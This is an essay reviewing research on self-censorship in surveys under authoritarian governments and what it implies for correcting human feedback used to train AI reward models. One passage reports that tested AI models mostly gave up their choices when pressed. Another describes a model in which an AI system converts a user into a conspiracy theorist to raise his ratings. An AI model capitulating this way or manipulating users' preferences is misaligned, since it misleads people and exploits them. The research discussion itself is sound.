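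A one-sentence reminder about surveillance raised the share of respondents who chose "prefer not to answer" on a question about a war by about 3 percentage points, from around 30 percent. It had no effect on a harmless question about long working hours. The reminder is unlikely to have changed anyone's opinion of the war within a minute, so the increase was almost certainly self-censorship.

People who don't answer can also distort the results, even if no one lies. In the comparison group, 25.1 percent called the invasion justified and 43.3 percent called it unjustified. After the reminder, the figures were 26.0 and 39.2 percent. Support among those who answered therefore rose from 37 to 40 percent, mainly because fewer critics of the invasion answered. Chance could explain a change this small on one question, but a larger change of the same kind would seriously mislead a pollster who counted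 only those who answered.

The reminder raised refusals by about 6 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 1 point among everyone else. Karpa thinks this is because this group has a better idea of which opinions are risky. But they were also more willing to answer in general, so the others may already have been refusing about as often as they ever would.

The promise of privacy made no difference to how many people answered, so either few people in the comparison group were holding back or few believed the promise. Disbelief would have been reasonable, given the government's record of intercepting internet traffic.

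### Shanghai before and after a purge

On September 25, 2006, Chinese state television announced that the Communist Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, its popular chief in Shanghai, for corruption. Most foreign media described the dismissal as a power struggle. Interviewers for a national survey happened to be working in Shanghai at the time, and questioned 119 people before the announcement and 281 after it. In *Lying or Believing?*, Jiang and Yang compared the two groups' answers to see how the purge affected what people said. From the difference, they subtracted any change in answers in the rest of China over the same weeks, in case something else had affected the whole country.

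Jiang and Yang compared two sets of questions. Some openly tested loyalty, such as whether following the government can never be wrong. Others were less obviously political, such as how happy people were, whether the courts always agree with the government on major cases, and which group had gained most in the past ten years. They reasoned that people who believed the corruption charge against Chen would be pleased to see a corrupt official caught, while people who thought he was the victim of a power struggle would be unhappier and more cynical about the courts.

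After the announcement, stated support in Shanghai rose by about a third of a standard deviation, while support measured by the indirect questions fell by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. People also expressed more support to older interviewers, whom they could more easily mistake for officials. This pattern had not been clear before the purge, so fear is a more likely explanation for the rise in stated support than a sudden increase in loyalty.

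The gap between the two measures grew most among the richest fifth of residents, people with a college education, daily internet users and public employees. Jiang and Yang think these people were both more likely to doubt the official story and more likely to suffer for saying so. Indirect support fell even further among private employees than among public employees, but private employees didn't claim to be more loyal. This fits Kuran's formula, since people whose jobs depend on the state have more to gain from a reputation for loyalty. Pretense and silence also seem to be common in different groups, because in other Chinese surveys less educated people most often left questions unanswered.

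The indirect questions are the weak point, because a resident could sincerely be both sad to lose Chen and impressed that the government had acted so firmly. Jiang and Yang checked whether people had gained confidence in a stronger leadership, which might have led them to want the state to run more industries or to expect their families to become better off. They found neither, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

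Baik and Shen (2025) reanalyzed the Shanghai interviews in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, grouping people by their pattern of answers. Before the purge, 63 percent gave consistently favorable answers and 37 percent gave more critical ones. Afterward, 65 percent were consistently favorable, but only 6 percent were consistently critical. The other 29 percent tended to agree that it is always right to follow the government, or to avoid that question, but were critical on other questions. The simplest explanation is that most of the critics had started to hide their views on the most dangerous question.

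But the two analyses disagree about which answers were honest. Jiang and Yang assumed that people would feign loyalty when asked whether to respect the government over the courts. Baik and Shen found that people with mixed answers were critical on what seems to be the same question, and concluded that criticism there was fairly safe. They also warn that mixed answers can be sincere, since a person may believe both in following the government and in independent courts. And some of the 65 percent whose answers were always favorable could have been hiding every critical opinion.

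### What a gap leaves open

The next table applies this problem to five teachers who all praise the exam lists when a researcher asks them directly.

| Teacher | At twenty-five | Today, if sure nobody is watching | What she counts in a list experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has always liked the lists | For | For | For |
| Came to like them under pressure | Against | For | For |
| Still dislikes them and distrusts the researcher | Against | Against | For |
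| Still dislikes them and trusts the researcher | Against | Against | Against |
| Started to dislike them last year and trusts the researcher | For | Against | Against |

If the method works as intended, a gap between direct and indirect answers shows that people are concealing something now, but not that they have concealed it for long. The last two teachers would produce the same gap, although only one has kept her original opinion. In Shanghai, people apparently hid an opinion about a dismissal that was days or weeks old.

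The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. The first three teachers give the same answer to every question, so Tang's result in China could mean that his respondents had always supported the government, had come to support it under pressure, or didn't trust the interviewer. More list experiments with better lists would help with the third possibility, but they wouldn't separate the first two because they don't measure what respondents used to think.

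### Ukraine after the famine

Between 1932 and 1934, more than three million people starved to death in Soviet Ukraine. Officials had responded to a poor harvest by confiscating food and forbidding hungry villagers to look for it elsewhere. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) compared 386 districts where the famine varied in deadliness and traced their politics from 1941 to 2017. Because Moscow might have been harsher toward districts that already opposed it, they relied on natural conditions that had made the famine worse in some places than others.

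| Period | Moscow's power to punish | What they measured | Districts hit hardest by the famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–1944 | Uncertain, under German occupation | Scarcity of pro-Soviet partisan camps | More opposed to Moscow |
| 1946–1958 | Strong | Votes against the only candidate | More loyal |
| 1987–1991 | Crumbling | Protests against Soviet rule | More opposed |
| 2002–2014 | Weak | Votes for anti-Russian parties and candidates | More opposed |

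Later, in areas that pro-Russian separatists had recently controlled, people from communities hit hard by the famine were again more reluctant to express anti-Russian views.

This is some of the best evidence for the persistence view. The hardest-hit districts obeyed while protest was dangerous and protested once it became safe, as they would if their resentment had lasted and only the danger of showing it had changed. If decades of obedience had turned into sincere loyalty, these districts should have stayed loyal even then.

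But the resentment lasted in communities, not necessarily in the people who first felt it. Someone who was twenty in 1933 was seventy-four by 1987, so most of the protesters must have been born later. Rozenas and Zhukov expect parents, neighbors, schools and churches to have passed on political attitudes, and some of this may have happened in private conversations like those Scott described. A family can preserve an opinion that one member gives up, as long as another repeats it to the children.

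Much of the resentment probably also came from the famine itself. A farmer who had no strong opinion of Moscow in 1930 but hated it by 1934 would have had a well-founded hidden preference after the war, but one that formed under the pressure. The pressure seems to have turned people against the government, while fear made them act as if they supported it.

New information could explain the protests of 1987 to 1991 equally well. Soviet censorship was weakening, and people in the worst-hit districts may have learned for the first time how their relatives had died. In that case, they formed their opposition when it became safe, as Yurchak's account of Soviet life would suggest. The wartime evidence avoids this problem because many adults in 1941 had lived through the famine. Its own weakness is that a district that had lost many people also had fewer left to feed or hide partisans. Rozenas and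 Zhukov also tried other measures of wartime behavior.

### East Germans after reunification

The division of Germany gave economists a comparison that Ukraine lacks, because one part of the country lived under communism for about 45 years while the other didn't. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought East Germans might have either turned strongly against the state that had controlled their lives or come to think they needed it. Econlib describes it as surprising that the people with first-hand experience of socialism trusted markets less.

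Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans wanted more redistribution and state intervention than West Germans did, even after allowing for differences in what each group stood to gain. The gap was largest among older people, who had spent longer under communism. East Germans were moving toward West German opinion at a rate that would close the gap in one to two generations.

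Fear is a poor explanation for these answers, because nobody in reunified Germany would lose a job for telling an interviewer that the state should do less. If most East Germans had secretly wanted a free market, they could have said so. The result therefore favors the change view over the persistence view on this question, although East Germans could have sincerely liked state pensions and still hidden their hatred of the secret police.

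The gap between East and West Germans is much weaker evidence that *concealment* changes preferences. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions two possible causes, teaching in schools and getting used to a large public sector, either of which could affect people who had never hidden an opinion. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that the gap still existed 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. They also found signs that parents had passed their preferences on to children born after reunification, too late to have acquired them by praising the East German government.

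Selective migration might explain part of the gap without anyone changing their mind. About a fifth of East Germany's population left between 1945 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. Suppose 60 percent of the original population favored redistribution, but only 20 percent of those who left did. Among those who stayed, the share in favor would be 70 percent:

(60 − 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 70

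The East would look 10 points more favorable to redistribution than before, although nobody had changed their mind. This could also help explain why the gap was largest among older people, who had been adults when leaving was still possible and had chosen to stay. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought migration was unlikely to account for the whole effect. Sascha Becker and colleagues later added that the two regions had differed before the division. The future East had more working-class people, more Communist voters, and fewer churchgoers.

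### The value of free speech

Nikolova and Popova (2023), in *Echoes of the Past*, used the same comparison to study how censorship had affected people's opinion of free speech. A long-running German survey had asked people to rank four political goals: peace, citizens' influence on decisions, low prices and free speech. A score of 4 means a person ranked free speech first, and 1 means last. In 1996, the average score was 1.8 among East Germans and 2.2 among West Germans.

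Nikolova and Popova estimate that, on average, East Germans ranked free speech about half a position lower than West Germans of similar age, income and other circumstances. By 2016 the gap had shrunk from 0.50 to 0.37 positions. At that rate, it would disappear around 2075.

Among the 3,195 people who answered in all three survey years (1996, 2006 and 2016), the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Some individuals therefore changed their answers, and the narrowing can't be explained only by older people dying. At that rate, the gap would close around 2038, nearly forty years earlier than the previous estimate. Both dates assume a steady pace, which is doubtful because preferences on redistribution have been converging more slowly over time.

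Nikolova and Popova suggest that people who had lived with punishment for speaking may have come to value speech less. Under this version of the change view, long self-censorship would weaken both the hidden opinion and the wish to express it. The teacher might still dislike the exam lists but no longer care whether she can criticize them.

However, the evidence linking the gap to repression is mixed. Counties where the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more informers didn't differ clearly from others in how people ranked free speech. In a separate survey of former communist countries, people whose families had suffered political repression were one to three percentage points less likely to call free speech or a free press important. These families probably differed from others in many ways before the repression.

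A ranking also shows only what people value relative to other things. An East German who worried about prices in 1996 might have ranked low inflation first and free speech lower, even if she cared about free speech as much as anyone in the West. Surveys from early 1990, though not fully representative, had found broad support for free speech in East Germany. Her ranking in 1996 could reflect the six difficult years after reunification more than the forty years of censorship before it. And if the people who cared most about speaking freely were the most likely to leave before 1961, migration would also produce this gap.

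### Uncensored news in Beijing

Starting in late 2015, Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen students 18 months of free access to software that let them reach websites the Chinese government had blocked. The rest of the censorship system stayed in place. Only 55 percent of the students who got the software without further encouragement activated it, and fewer than 5 percent of those who used it regularly often visited foreign news sites. If the students had been longing to read forbidden news, they should have started reading it at once.

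Fear may have kept some students away from foreign news, since they knew the software logged their activity. But many used it to look at pornography, which suggests they weren't very worried about the log. Chen and Yang think most students didn't expect foreign news to tell them anything valuable.

Another group of students received encouragement to read foreign news. Over four months they were sent newsletters about it, then four short quizzes whose answers were on the Chinese edition of The New York Times, with a prize of $2.50 for each correct answer. The students started reading the site once the quizzes began, and kept reading it for more than a year after the prizes stopped. By the end, their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on an eleven-point scale than that of students without the encouragement. The encouraged students were also more likely to want fundamental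 changes in China's political system and to plan on studying abroad.

The encouraged students seem to have changed their minds because they learned something, rather than revealed opinions they had been hiding. The students without encouragement answered the same surveys under the same conditions, and the list experiment at the start had found no sign that students were concealing their distrust. This supports Kuran's argument that censorship shapes private preferences by limiting the reasons people hear. It is also a practical example of the idealization view, because these students wanted something different once they had more information.

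More information didn't always make the students more accurate, though. Chen and Yang paid them for good predictions of where the Shanghai stock index would finish in 2017. It closed at 3,307. The encouraged students had predicted about 3,046 on average, while those who read only censored news had predicted about 3,364, which was closer. One better forecast doesn't show that censored news is better. But The New York Times also chooses which stories to run, so a student who adds it to her reading has a wider range of information, but not necessarily the full information that Harsanyi's definition requires.

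The students also still lived under the same government, so the experiment shows what some of them came to think after reading more, but not what they would think after years in which they and everyone around them could also speak freely. When one student learned about a censored event, the chance that a roommate knew about it rose by only about 13 percentage points. In a free country they might have argued about the event, and that might have changed their minds again.

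### Following the same people

Testing directly whether long self-censorship preserves or changes an opinion requires knowing what a person thought before the pressure, privately during it, and after it ended, and none of these studies established all three.

| Study | Did it question the same people more than once? | When it questioned them |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Yang | No | Before and after one purge, under the same government throughout |
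| Karpa | No | Once, under pressure |
| Rozenas and Zhukov | No, it compared districts | During and after Soviet rule |
| Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln | Not from before communism | After reunification |
| Nikolova and Popova | Yes, for 3,195 people | Seven, 17 and 27 years after the Wall fell |
| Chen and Yang | Yes, for 1,372 people who finished | Before, during and just after they had uncensored news |

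Chen and Yang came closest, because they surveyed students before and after giving them access to blocked news. But the students had grown up with censorship, which had already had about twenty years to influence their opinions by the first survey. Nikolova and Popova's survey followed people for longer but began too late. An East German who ranked free speech last in 1996 might have ranked it first in 1948 and later lost interest, or she might never have cared about it. If she slowly ranked it higher after 1996, her opinion may have been changing, or an old caution may have been fading, as in the worked example of the teacher under a new head.

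Even a survey from 1948 might not have helped much, because East Germans had lived under Nazi rule before communism. Someone who was twenty at the last free national election before Hitler took power was seventy-seven when the Wall fell. Most younger East Germans had by then never held an adult political opinion that they could safely express in their own country, so they had no preference from before the pressure to compare with what they said in 1996.

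## What this means for correcting human feedback to AI systems

An AI developer who suspects that raters are censoring themselves can use the ratings as they are or try to correct them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) examines what a correction assumes. The usual training procedure already assumes that one true reward function lies behind people's ratings, apart from random noise. Correcting for a psychological distortion also seems to require that the distortion hides people's "true" values. The paper asks whether these values correspond to anything real, whether a correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback. It leaves all three questions open. When raters censor themselves, the answer to the first question depends on the rater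 and on which of her preferences the developer wants to recover.

### One set of ratings and three reward gaps

Suppose a parent asks whether schools should post exam ranks, and a developer asks 1,000 teachers to compare two answers. Answer X defends the practice and answer Y criticizes it. The teachers' employers can see the ratings, and 70 percent of the teachers choose X. If they trusted a promise of anonymity, 55 percent would choose it. Before the pressure began, 30 percent would have chosen it.

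Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and assumes that the share of people who prefer X depends only on the gap between the two scores. If that share is p, and ln is the natural logarithm, the gap is:

score of X − score of Y = ln(p / (1 − p))

| What the developer trains on | Share preferring X | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings as given | 70 percent | +0.85 |
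| Present unobserved preferences | 55 percent | +0.20 |
| Earlier preferences | 30 percent | −0.85 |

Correcting the feedback to match what the teachers would say in private today leaves X narrowly ahead. Correcting it to match what they used to think puts Y ahead by as much as X led at the start. The choice of target therefore decides which answer the language model learns to prefer. The table omits the teachers' later free preference because nobody can collect it yet.

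Even a narrow lead can have a large effect. One common form of the final training step multiplies the language model's odds of giving X rather than Y by e^(gap/β), where β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behavior. If the model initially gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, a gap of +0.20 makes it give X about 88 percent of the time. A gap of −0.85 reduces that to about once in 5,000 times, and neither rate reflects how divided the teachers are.

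An experiment with anonymous ratings could estimate the 55 percent, if the teachers believed their ratings were anonymous. It would suggest that about 150 of the 700 choices of X were insincere, but it wouldn't identify which ones. It also wouldn't show how much to correct the ratings of answers about school uniforms, a topic teachers may not be afraid to be honest about.

The 25 points between 55 and 30 percent are harder to interpret. They could come from teachers who came to believe their own praise, teachers who learned something about the lists, and new staff who replaced earlier critics. Correcting all the way to 30 percent would remove the effects of the pressure but also discard what people had learned, the loss of information that worries Conitzer and colleagues. It would also be easy to abuse. A developer who disliked exam lists could choose the 30 percent figure and call it a correction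 for censorship, and no one could prove this wrong from the 1,000 ratings.

### Tests that a hidden opinion could pass

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response: non-attitudes and constructed preferences, both described in earlier survey research; measurement artifacts, which come from a faulty task or a misreading; and genuine preferences. A genuine preference should stay the same over time and under different wordings, fit the person's related attitudes, and predict what she does.

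Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two data sets. In PRISM, people score replies from AI systems, and in PluriHarms, people score how harmful a request to an AI system is, from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By that standard, 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

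The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. More than half of those 673 comparisons involved requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to differ in harmfulness, so raters had good reason to score them differently. Where the two requests meant the same thing, the scores still differed by more than 30 points in about 17 percent of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

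They sorted only 44 cases into their four categories. In each case, one person's scores for identical replies to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of response | Cases |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 |
| Constructed preference | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 |
| Genuine but not yet settled preference | 1 |

One of the non-attitudes came from a person who scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so few people with firm preferences would have been among them. We therefore can't infer that only one rating in 44 is genuine.

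The inconsistency also affected group decisions. In the small groups of raters typical of this work, removing the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Some of that difference may be arithmetic, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

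Their tests are meant to identify people who have no stable opinion, not people who are hiding one. This seems to imply that a fully internalized view would pass all four tests and that well-rehearsed concealment might pass most of them, although they did not test this. The next table adds a fifth test, which varies the pressure.

| Test | Teacher with no opinion | Teacher who came to like the lists | Teacher who hides her dislike |
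|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer months later | Often fails | Passes | Passes |
| Same answer to a reworded question | Often fails | Passes | Passes |
| Answer fits her related views | Often fails | Passes | Passes if she has rehearsed those too |
| Answer predicts what she does | Often fails | Passes | Passes where others can see her |
| Same answer when she trusts a promise of anonymity | Often fails | Passes | Fails |

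Like a list experiment, even the fifth test can't distinguish a teacher who came to like the lists from one who always did.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related blind spot. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give perfectly consistent ratings, even though she is measuring something other than what the developer intended. A frightened rater may similarly read "Which answer is better?" as "Which answer can I safely be seen to choose?" every time.

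Removing inconsistent raters could make self-censorship distort the data more. Suppose 40 of 100 raters always choose X because it is safe, and the other 60 waver, choosing X 40 percent of the time. X gets 64 percent of the choices. If the developer drops half of the waverers for inconsistency, X's share rises to 74 percent.

### Asking raters what they meant

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt another way of correcting ratings, which is to go back to the raters and ask about their choices. Fifty people chose the better of two AI replies in a series of comparisons. Four times per person, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One person who had chosen a reply explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star was then shown one that called Lucifer a planet,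 and praised it as "specific and accurate."

Johansson and Hall had found the same effect, called choice blindness, with photographs of faces. The participants may have had a good reason for their original choice and forgotten it, since the text was unfamiliar and the second page no longer displayed both replies, so the result doesn't show that the choices were arbitrary. But if a developer had later asked them what they had really preferred, they would have confidently explained the wrong answer.

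In a questionnaire afterward, nine participants described the swapping, although they had objected to none of it at the time. They may have noticed it and kept quiet, or worked it out only when the questionnaire raised the subject. Wu argues that the distinction makes no difference to the training data, because the label is the same either way. But it matters to anyone who wants to correct the label, since a person who noticed and kept quiet still knows what she first chose.

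Wu also trained reward models on data in which a growing share of the labels were deliberately wrong. With 10 percent of labels reversed at random, the models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the effect on the average reward gap. In the smaller of two models, that gap halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong. In the larger, it halved at about 33 percent.

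Self-censorship is likely to do more harm than random errors of the same size, because the false labels all favor the same side. Suppose 450 of 1,000 teachers really prefer X and the rest prefer Y. Reversing 150 of their labels at random raises the count for X to about 465, so most labels still favor Y. If 150 frightened teachers switch from Y to X, the count rises to 600 and most labels favor X. The usual accuracy check would also be misleading, because the developer would compare the reward model's predictions with more ratings from the same frightened people.

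Developers can replace human raters with AI models that compare the answers. These models don't risk losing a job over their judgments, but they learned from text by people who may have censored themselves to protect their own jobs. Pressure can also affect the models' answers directly. Wu tested fifteen models, which newer ones have since surpassed. Nine of them almost always objected when an experimenter calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. When the experimenter instead pressed the models to abandon a choice they had made, the typical model did so about 91 percent of the time.

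### People who know they are training an AI

Raters may also change their answers because they want to influence the AI system. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. In five experiments, people who knew that their decisions would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even when only strangers would later deal with the AI. Those who played again after learning that the training was over kept rejecting unfair offers.

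In the first experiment in Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, 213 people responded to proposals for splitting $10. Participants who knew they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others did, but responded to larger offers in the same way. Everyone was paid 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost at most 15 cents. A picture of a webcam reminded the training group in every round that the AI was learning from them, so some of the effect may come from feeling watched.

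Treiman and colleagues conclude that what people do while training an AI need not match their baseline preferences. But the baseline is not clearly the truer of the two. A woman who accepts $2 for herself, but rejects it when accepting would teach a machine to make such offers, may be answering two different questions honestly. A developer who corrected her behavior to match the baseline would lose her opinion about how machines should treat people.

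She may not have thought about it that carefully. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024), the researchers had not asked about motives, and Kool thought the experiment might have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool looked into this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) by letting people train an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Some would be making those proposals themselves, so they stood to gain by teaching it to accept low offers. They still tended to reject unfair offers, which suggests they were acting more on intuition than calculation.

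The finding that matters most for correcting censorship is that people kept rejecting unfair offers after they had lost their original reason for doing so, much like the teacher after the old head leaves. The experiment can't show whether they had come to care more about fairness or were continuing out of habit. Either way, a developer who promises raters anonymity halfway through a long job may not get the answers they would have given at the start.

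Telling people how their responses will be used also affects some more than others. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but didn't read how. They behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. The readers chose to read, so they may already have been different. If a notice that employers can see the ratings works the same way, it will frighten mainly the raters who read it, and subtracting the same amount from everyone's ratings would overcorrect the ratings of those who didn't.

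### Naming a target

A developer could state which preference the correction aims at and defend that choice. The present unobserved preference is the easiest to defend, because anonymous ratings give some evidence of it and the developer doesn't have to guess what raters would prefer if they had lived differently. But this choice assumes that raters believe the promise of anonymity, and it accepts whatever the pressure has already done to their opinions. Aiming at the earlier preference would undo those effects, but only if the developer had records from before the pressure and was willing to discard what people had learned since. To aim at an idealized preference, the developer would have to choose the ideal conditions and the date when the pressure is assumed to have stopped.

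Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that the choice would be hard even for a developer who knew all of a person's preferences at every moment. In their model, how someone rates an outcome depends on her current state of mind, and the AI system's actions can change that state. They compare eight possible targets, and each has a serious weakness. Four of them resemble the candidates for the teacher's true preference:

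| Target | What it would mean for the teacher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | What she wanted at the start | Can hold her to views she has good reason to give up |
| Real-time reward | What she wants at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | What she wants at the end | Ignores any objection she had along the way |
| Privileged reward | What she would want in some chosen state of mind | Someone has to choose the state |

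Carroll and colleagues illustrate the real-time target with an example in which an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. He rates the first exposure at −100. After it changes him, he rates each further one at +100, so the total is positive by the third exposure and the system does best by converting him. Similarly, a head who wanted only to maximize staff satisfaction might prefer to teach everyone to love the exam lists rather than abolish them.

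Training on the initial reward avoids that incentive but may cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose the developer trains on the 70 percent figure as if it were sincere, and the language model defends exam lists to every parent and new teacher who asks. Those parents and teachers hear fewer objections, and more of them may sincerely choose X in the next round of ratings. Collecting new ratings wouldn't necessarily help, because people whose views have changed may ask for more answers like these. A model trained on censored feedback could thus contribute to the internalization that Kuran described.

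Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious target, under which the AI system should act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The next table uses invented scores to compare three answers with giving no answer.

| Answer | The teacher at twenty-five | The teacher at forty-five |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the lists | −3 | +3 |
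| Criticizes the lists | +4 | −1 |
| Sets out the case on each side | +1 | +1 |

Only the last answer is acceptable to both teachers, and the developer can choose it without deciding which one has the true preference. But the developer has to know both columns, and the rule lets every possible version of the teacher veto an answer. If another year of pressure could make her unable to tolerate any criticism of the lists, silence would be the only acceptable response. In Bob's case, the rule already requires the system to do nothing.

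The same equations could describe a good teacher changing a pupil's mind or a manipulator changing Bob's. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a developer choosing between targets must judge which influences are acceptable, and would still have to do so with a complete record of someone's preferences.

### Keeping several reward models

The developer could also postpone the choice. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combining the predictions by an explicit rule. A developer worried about censorship could train one reward model on signed ratings, another on anonymous ones, and a third on older ratings if any exist. This would keep information that a single correction would discard, and show where the signed and anonymous ratings differ most, which is probably where people are most afraid.

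Someone still has to choose the rule. In the exam-list example, the average of the three reward gaps is +0.07, so X wins narrowly. If the developer leaves out the signed ratings, the average is −0.32 and Y wins.

Some rules for combining ratings protect against particular kinds of misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Her honest score would make the average 5, but by reporting 0 she can lower it to 4, closer to what she wants. If the developer uses the median instead, it stays at 6 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median doesn't correct for fear that all the raters share. If all three privately think the answer deserves 3 but report 6 to protect themselves, the median is still 6.

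A single reward model can also hide disagreements that have nothing to do with fear. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, also used PRISM, analyzing 1,500 people's written descriptions of how an AI should behave. The most common request was truthfulness, which 49 percent wanted, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. If the experts supported exam lists, two people who asked for truthfulness could choose opposite answers. Separate reward models could preserve such disagreements.

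Conitzer and colleagues extend the idea by asking whether different groups should have different AI systems. They note that a national government may need one system for everyone, and that systems with different goals might conflict. Self-censorship adds another difficulty. If teachers have to join a group openly, a secret critic of the lists has a reason to join the supporters' group. And if she is afraid in every setting where developers collect ratings, all the reward models will agree on X, however many there are.

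### Setting preferences aside

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change and conflict across contexts. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that favoring simple explanations isn't enough to infer people's preferences from their behavior. The paper proposes that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its standards. An assistant that advises parents, for example, might have to describe the evidence on exam lists accurately and say where teachers disagree. A developer could apply that standard without knowing what any particular teacher secretly wants.

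This approach still depends on people speaking freely when they negotiate the standard. If the head attends the meeting, the teachers may agree that a good assistant "supports school policy," and the agreement will be as distorted as the ratings were. A secret ballot would protect the teachers in the final vote, but it couldn't include a proposal that nobody had dared to make.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to negotiation for a different reason. They fear that people with harmful values would write them into the standard. They propose a fixed minimum instead, under which AI systems should aim at competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local values only where these limits allow. Critics reply that this minimum is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a tradition,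 but argue that it differs from ordinary values because outside evidence can test it. They point out that flattery and intimidation cannot change an outcome. If exam records show that weaker pupils' marks fall after a school posts ranks, the AI system should say so, even if 70 percent of teachers prefer the opposite answer.

The teacher's two idealized selves disagreed about how to weigh stronger pupils' gains against weaker pupils' losses, and the records don't show which of them was right. Kazeev and Phan leave such choices to users' goals and to legitimate differences in values, so a developer who wanted to reflect teachers' values would again have to decide which of the teachers' preferences to use.

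Kazeev and Phan trust what people say they want from AI, such as honesty, more than what they reward in the moment, such as flattery. They have good evidence that people reward flattery, but stated ideals are what people are most likely to adjust for an audience. This matters little for accuracy, which a developer can check against the facts, but more for aspirations that no outside evidence can test. For example, a teacher may say she aspires to whatever her school admires.

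The lawfulness requirement is awkward where the law imposes censorship. When a law only forbids mentioning something, Kazeev and Phan think the AI system should interpret the ban as narrowly as possible and tell users about it if that is legal. Some governments go further and require models to endorse particular claims. If those claims are false, they say, the developer has to obey or leave the market. This is much like the teacher's choice between praising the lists and giving up her career.
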